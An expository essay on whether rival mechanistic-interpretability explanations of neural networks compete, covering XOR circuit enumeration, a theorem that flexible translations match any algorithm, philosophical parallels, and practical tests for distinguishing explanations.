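In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network small enough to test every possible circuit in it. It has two inputs, A and B, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computes *exclusive or* (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. An explanation had to identify the parts that compute the output and the logic gates they carry out. A logic gate is a simple rule for combining 0s and 1s. For example, AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, and OR gives 1 if at least one is.

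Researchers usually either find a circuit and then interpret it, or choose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried both. They ran every circuit as if it were a separate network, and 85 circuits always gave the right answer. They then assigned logic gates to the units of each of these circuits in every way consistent with the activations. This produced 45,543 explanations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

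For the search that began with algorithms, they listed 56 ways to build XOR from simpler gates and tested two. One computes "A or B, but not both", and the other computes "A without B, or B without A". Both matched the network perfectly under interchange interventions, in a total of 159 places.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that began with algorithms. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

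Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Most of the explanations they found are incompatible by this definition, but this doesn't mean that accepting one requires rejecting the others.

### Which explanations disagree

An invented network that computes the XOR of A and B shows the difference. Its first hidden layer has two units, u = A + B and v = ReLU(A + B − 1). The second hidden layer copies them as u′ and v′. The output is u′ − 2v′, and any value above 0.5 counts as a 1.

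| A, B | u | v | Output total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The unit u is above 0 when A or B is 1, and v is above 0 when both are, so the network computes "A or B, but not both". We can locate the OR in either u or u′, and the AND in either v or v′. That gives four ways to locate the same algorithm in the network, and all four pass every interchange intervention. Méloux and colleagues would count these as four incompatible explanations. But u causes u′ and v causes v′, so the explanations refer to different links in the same causal chains, and each is right about the units it mentions.

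Someone might instead read u as computing XOR by itself, because u is 1 exactly when one input is 1. On this reading, u already contains the answer and v has no effect on it. The two readings give the same answers for all four inputs, but different answers if we run (1,0) and copy in the value of v from a run on (1,1). The answer should be 0 on the OR-and-AND reading, since both gates are now on, but stay 1 on the XOR reading. The total is 1 − 2 = −1, so the answer is 0 and the XOR reading is false.

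These two readings do compete, but nobody could have discovered that by watching the network run normally. Méloux and colleagues checked their assignments of logic gates against activations on ordinary inputs. Some of the 45,543 explanations may therefore compete in the same way, but the paper doesn't sort them by what they predict under interventions.

The 85 circuits need a different check. In the small equality network, removing g3 and g4 leaves the answers to all sixteen inputs unchanged, so that network also has at least two circuits that work alone. The smaller circuit is enough, but g3 can still affect the answer. On the input (1,1,1,0), setting g3 to 1 changes the answer from "no" to "yes". Running a circuit alone tests whether it can do the job, but doesn't show that the parts left out do nothing.

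The 159 perfect matches need not contradict each other. If two algorithms both match the network's answer after every intervention they cover, they give the same answer for any intervention they both cover. They conflict if someone also claims, for example, that one of them is the only algorithm the network uses.

Some disagreements have no consequences for interventions. Méloux and colleagues mention Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which they say posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Kim and Pereboom also agree about what would happen in every experiment on the small network, but disagree about how many causes there are. Interventions can't settle their dispute, though they can decide between explanations that differ about what a network does.

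### A theorem about any algorithm and any network

A perfect match can also be true and tell us almost nothing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers may translate a network's activations into new variables in any way they like, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

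- Someone could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, for each possible answer, some set of activations leads to that answer.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
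- The network solves the task.

We can see why such a result is possible from the network that looks up stored answers to the equality task instead of comparing the pairs. Suppose it turns each of the sixteen inputs into a number from 0 to 15, so (1,0,1,1) becomes 11. One hidden unit holds the number, and a spare unit does nothing. The next step takes the number, rounds it to the nearest whole number and retrieves the answer, which for 11 is "no".

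Suppose we want to claim that the network computes *First*, the comparison of the first pair. We describe the hidden layer with two new variables, *First* and the number of the input. On an ordinary run, *First* is always "different" for input number 11. If we copy *First* from a run where the first pair matches, we get "same" with 11, a combination that never occurs on an ordinary run. Nothing yet determines which activation that combination stands for, so we can choose one.

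The algorithm's answer in this case is "yes", so we let the combination stand for an activation of 0.1. The network rounds this to 0, the number for (0,0,0,0), and the stored answer for that input is "yes". Each of the sixteen such combinations can have its own decimal. Every interchange intervention on *First* will then give the algorithm's answer, but only because we wrote the answers into the translation.

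The general proof goes through the network layer by layer. Because each layer keeps all the information about the input, it can hold any variable that depends on the input. Interventions create combinations of values that don't occur on ordinary runs, and the translation can pair each with an activation that leads to the right answer. The spare unit stores the algorithm's earlier variables for use in later layers.

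The theorem doesn't apply to the hand-made equality network, because that network's first hidden layer doesn't preserve the value of x1. Sutter and colleagues argue that large language models lose much less information. They prove that, ignoring rounding, an untrained language model of the usual design almost certainly keeps every input distinct.

### Matching an algorithm to an untrained model

A translation that exists in theory might be impossible to find. Sutter and colleagues therefore compared using no translation, a linear one such as a rotation, and a flexible one learned by a second neural network whose calculations can be run backwards.

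On the equality task, linear translations again matched the two comparisons much less well in the third layer than in the first. With flexible translations, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. So a researcher using linear translations would conclude that the two comparisons are no longer separate by the third layer, while one using flexible translations would not. The flexible method also scored more than 80% on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing.

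Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, again on completing sentences like the one about John and Mary. The algorithm checks whether the second half of the sentence repeats the two names in the same order as the first half or in reverse, and uses this to pick the name to output. Only the two largest models learned the task. But before any training, when none of the models could do it, the flexible translation matched all of them to the algorithm perfectly.

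This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The random weights had not learned the algorithm, so the match must depend on what the translation learned. In the largest model, the flexible translation scored close to 100% throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task at about step 3,000. The linear translation's score improved roughly as the model did.

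The flexible translation matched poorly, however, when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names that were not in its training examples. On the equality task, it never got much above 50% for the algorithm that stores the first object. They suspect that this translation wasn't powerful enough, since further experiments suggested that the information was in the network.

Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to an older one about *probes*, small models that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to work out the property itself, so its success doesn't show that the network represents that property. Researchers proposed several ways to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never agreed on one. Sutter and colleagues see the same choice here, because a linear translation may miss what a network stores non-linearly, while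 an unrestricted one can find anything.

### Rocks, walls and programs

Philosophers had met a version of this problem long before. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that, by a loose enough standard, an ordinary object such as a rock carries out every program of a simple kind. Suppose a program goes from state A to state B and back to A. A rock's physical state is slightly different at every moment, so we can pick three moments and call its state "A" at the first and third and "B" at the second. Under these labels, the rock goes through the program's states in order. John Searle made a similar point about a wall in 1992.

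The usual reply is that running a program requires more than passing through a sequence of states. David Chalmers added that the system must have separate parts corresponding to the parts of the program's state, with the right causal relations between them. The rock fails this standard because our labels don't determine what it would have done had it started in state B.

Sutter and colleagues don't discuss these arguments, but Geiger and colleagues describe the Sutter theorem as an even stronger argument of the same type. The theorem gives the algorithm's variables separate places in the network and covers what would happen under interventions, so Chalmers's reply isn't enough to exclude the translation of the lookup network. In that translation, as with Putnam's rock, somebody chose the labels after finding out which results they had to produce.

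### Whether prediction can restrict the translations

Geiger and colleagues see value in the theorem because its proof shows how to control a network in terms people understand, such as "make it behave as if the first pair matched". On an interventionist theory of causal explanation, a good explanation gives us that sort of control. They think it is hard to ask more of an explanation that only has to cover one fixed list of inputs and outputs.

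For the lookup network, the recipe is to replace 11 with 0.1. It works, but we needed the right answers to write it, so following it teaches us nothing new about the task. In more complicated networks, the necessary changes may also be too hard to compute. Geiger and colleagues accept that this could make people reluctant to call such recipes explanations.

Their main reply is that we usually want to know what a system will do in cases we haven't tried. Suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces. If she does so by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, we should conclude that whatever she used to compare the faces doesn't represent sameness in general.

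The lookup network fails in this way on the input (2,0,1,0), because neither its stored answers nor our sixteen decimals cover it. The poor results on new names suggest that the flexible translations of language models have the same fault. Geiger and colleagues expect an explanation to generalize only if its variables are native to how the system works. They think this may justify using linear translations for neural networks, though a different restriction might suit brains.

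Linearity is the weaker part of this reply. Some small networks store sequences in a non-linear way, so a linear rule would reject true explanations of them. Sutter and colleagues also point out that we can't find out how networks store information by using a method that assumes the answer. They lean towards linear translations because the linear score rose as the model learned the task, but they admit they can't justify this formally. Even linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests they too can learn part of the task.

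Successful prediction is a better restriction because researchers can check it without first deciding what form the translation should take. It won't always leave a single explanation, since two may predict new cases equally well. To explain how a system will go on learning, researchers would also need to know how its training works.

### One true decomposition, or several useful ones

In a survey of open problems, Sharkey and colleagues (2025) describe the aim of dividing networks into parts as "carving neural networks at their joints". The image comes from Plato, who compared good classification to cutting up an animal at its natural joints. Other researchers talk about finding a network's true features. Williams and colleagues quote Sharkey's phrase and object that it presupposes that a network has a single natural division, regardless of what anyone wants to explain.

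Williams and colleagues defend *explanatory pluralism*, the view that understanding something often takes several models, each suited to a different purpose. A neuron's firing, for example, can be a simple step in the explanation of a reflex, but it also needs its own explanation in terms of channels that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. Neither explanation is more mechanistic or about something more real. They conclude that we should judge a way of dividing a network into parts by how well it helps us understand, predict and change the network. The best division for controlling a model's outputs may not be the best one for detecting deception.

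Defenders of joints can reply that something must explain why some divisions of a network are more useful than others. Researchers can't choose which translation will work on new names. In the trained equality network, one rotation revealed the comparisons and the original units did not, because of the network's weights. In one experiment on GPT-2, about half of the features reappeared almost every time researchers trained a new autoencoder, which would be odd if the division into features were only a matter of convenience.

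A pluralist can accept all of this, because prediction is already one of her standards. She denies only that the network's structure makes one division correct for every purpose. The image of joints is compatible with her view, since a skeleton has joints at the hip and in every finger, and a carver who follows them still has to decide how finely to cut.

Pluralism explains why accounts with different purposes or levels of detail can all be right. It doesn't alone explain the results of Méloux and colleagues, because they looked for conflicts between explanations with the same purpose and the same method of simplifying. They suggest that explanations may not need to be unique if they only have to help people predict and control a network. That seems right for the four places where we could locate the OR and the AND, but a pluralist still has to reject the claim that v has no effect.

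### Choosing between rivals

Competing explanations also arise in real research. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) reports a case in which Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. studied the same model on the same task and proposed mechanisms that can't both be right. To help decide which of two competing explanations to prefer, the paper lists *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The table applies some of them to the claim that the lookup network compares the first pair, with our sixteen decimals as the translation.

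| Virtue | What it measures | The claim about the lookup network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How probable the explanation makes the data it was based on | Perfect |
| Fruitfulness | How probable it makes data that people collect later | Poor, because it doesn't cover new inputs |
| Simplicity | How few things it posits, or how briefly someone can state it | Poor, because of the sixteen separate choices |
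| Being hard to vary | Whether small changes would make it worse | Poor, because other decimals would fit another algorithm |

They define the last of these with a formula:

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

We score an explanation E by its accuracy minus its complexity, Acc(E) − k(E). The explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise this score. Suppose it gives the data a probability of 1/4. Adding an exception that fits the data exactly would raise its accuracy by 2 bits. If stating the exception takes 10 bits, the score falls by 8 bits, so the exception isn't worth adding.

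Another virtue on the list is *co-explanation*, which an explanation has when it connects the observations it explains. Suppose an explanation implies that a single unit determines a model's answers to two yes-or-no questions, so the answers must agree, but gives no reason to expect "yes" over "no". The probability that both answers are "yes" is then 1/2, the same as for each answer alone. If the answers were unrelated, it would be 1/4. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think current methods neglect co-explanation, simplicity, the unification of different observations, and general laws about networks.

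Simplicity is harder to apply than it looks from the formula. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three ways to measure it and warn that these measures may rank explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should dismiss a completely different explanation just because it needs one more unit, and in their experiments simplicity never singled out one explanation. I would give more weight to fruitfulness, because it depends on data that nobody could have used to construct the explanation.

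### When two interpretations are the same

Explanations that look like rivals may be the same explanation in different words. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. It treats the results of Méloux and colleagues as cases in which the set of networks that implement one interpretation overlaps with the set that implement the other. We can extend this idea of equivalence to rival explanations if we keep the same units and the same kind of translation throughout.

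| Networks that implement each interpretation | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same networks | Equivalent | An algorithm, and a copy that writes 1 for "same" and 0 for "different" |
| Some networks in common | Compatible | The three-step algorithm, and one that computes only *First* before the answer |
| None in common | Rivals | The OR-and-AND reading of u and v, and the XOR reading |

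If translation is unrestricted, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. The same set of networks then implements each algorithm, so no two algorithms can be rivals.

Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so the 2026 paper estimates equivalence from samples. The method makes variants of two models by changing parts outside the circuit, which shouldn't affect how the model does the task. It then measures how well a linear map can turn one variant's activations into another's. The score is 0 if variants of the same model are always more alike than variants of different models, and 1 if they are more alike only half the time. A score of 1 means the two models probably share an interpretation.

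In one test, the task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained every number from 1 to 10. The researchers wrote six solutions by hand, four that sorted the list and two that counted its members, each with 100 variants. Pairs of models with the same solution scored high. Pairs with different sorting solutions scored 0.43 on average, while pairs that matched a sorting solution with a counting one scored 0.01. So the method can detect that two solutions share a general strategy even when their details differ.

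The method also gave reasonable results for the sentences about John and Mary. Scores averaged at least 0.73 within each model family, GPT-2 and Pythia, and 0.13 between them. This fits earlier evidence that the two families use different circuits, though a few pairs from different families scored higher for unclear reasons. The method depends on knowing which parts lie outside the circuit. If a large model has as many working circuits as the XOR network did, the result could depend on which one the researchers started with.

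### Tests for telling rivals from compatible descriptions

These results support several checks, which work best in roughly this order:

1. *Compare the claims.* Two explanations may concern different outputs, inputs or units. "This circuit is enough" and "that circuit is enough" can both be true, whereas "only this circuit matters" leaves no room for the other.
2. *Look for an intervention that divides them.* The most useful ones create combinations of values that ordinary inputs never produce, such as u from (1,0) with v from (1,1). If the explanations predict different answers, they compete, and the network's answer counts against at least one of them.
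3. *Try unusual inputs.* Williams and colleagues recommend studying edge cases and the ways in which a model breaks down, since different algorithms tend to fail differently. An input like (2,0,1,0) can separate comparing from retrieving without anyone looking inside the network.
4. *Test the translation.* Researchers can fit the same kind of translation to an untrained copy of the network, and try the original one on names or objects it has never met. If the untrained copy matches just as well, the match is no evidence that the network learned the algorithm.
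5. *Ask whether one network could implement both.* If it could, with the same units and the same kind of translation, then accepting one explanation doesn't require rejecting the other.

The explanatory virtues apply only after these checks, when two explanations do compete and the experiments haven't decided between them. If we use them earlier, we can end up rejecting a true explanation. For example, the three-step algorithm is much simpler than a list of 36 weights, but that is no reason to think the list is wrong.
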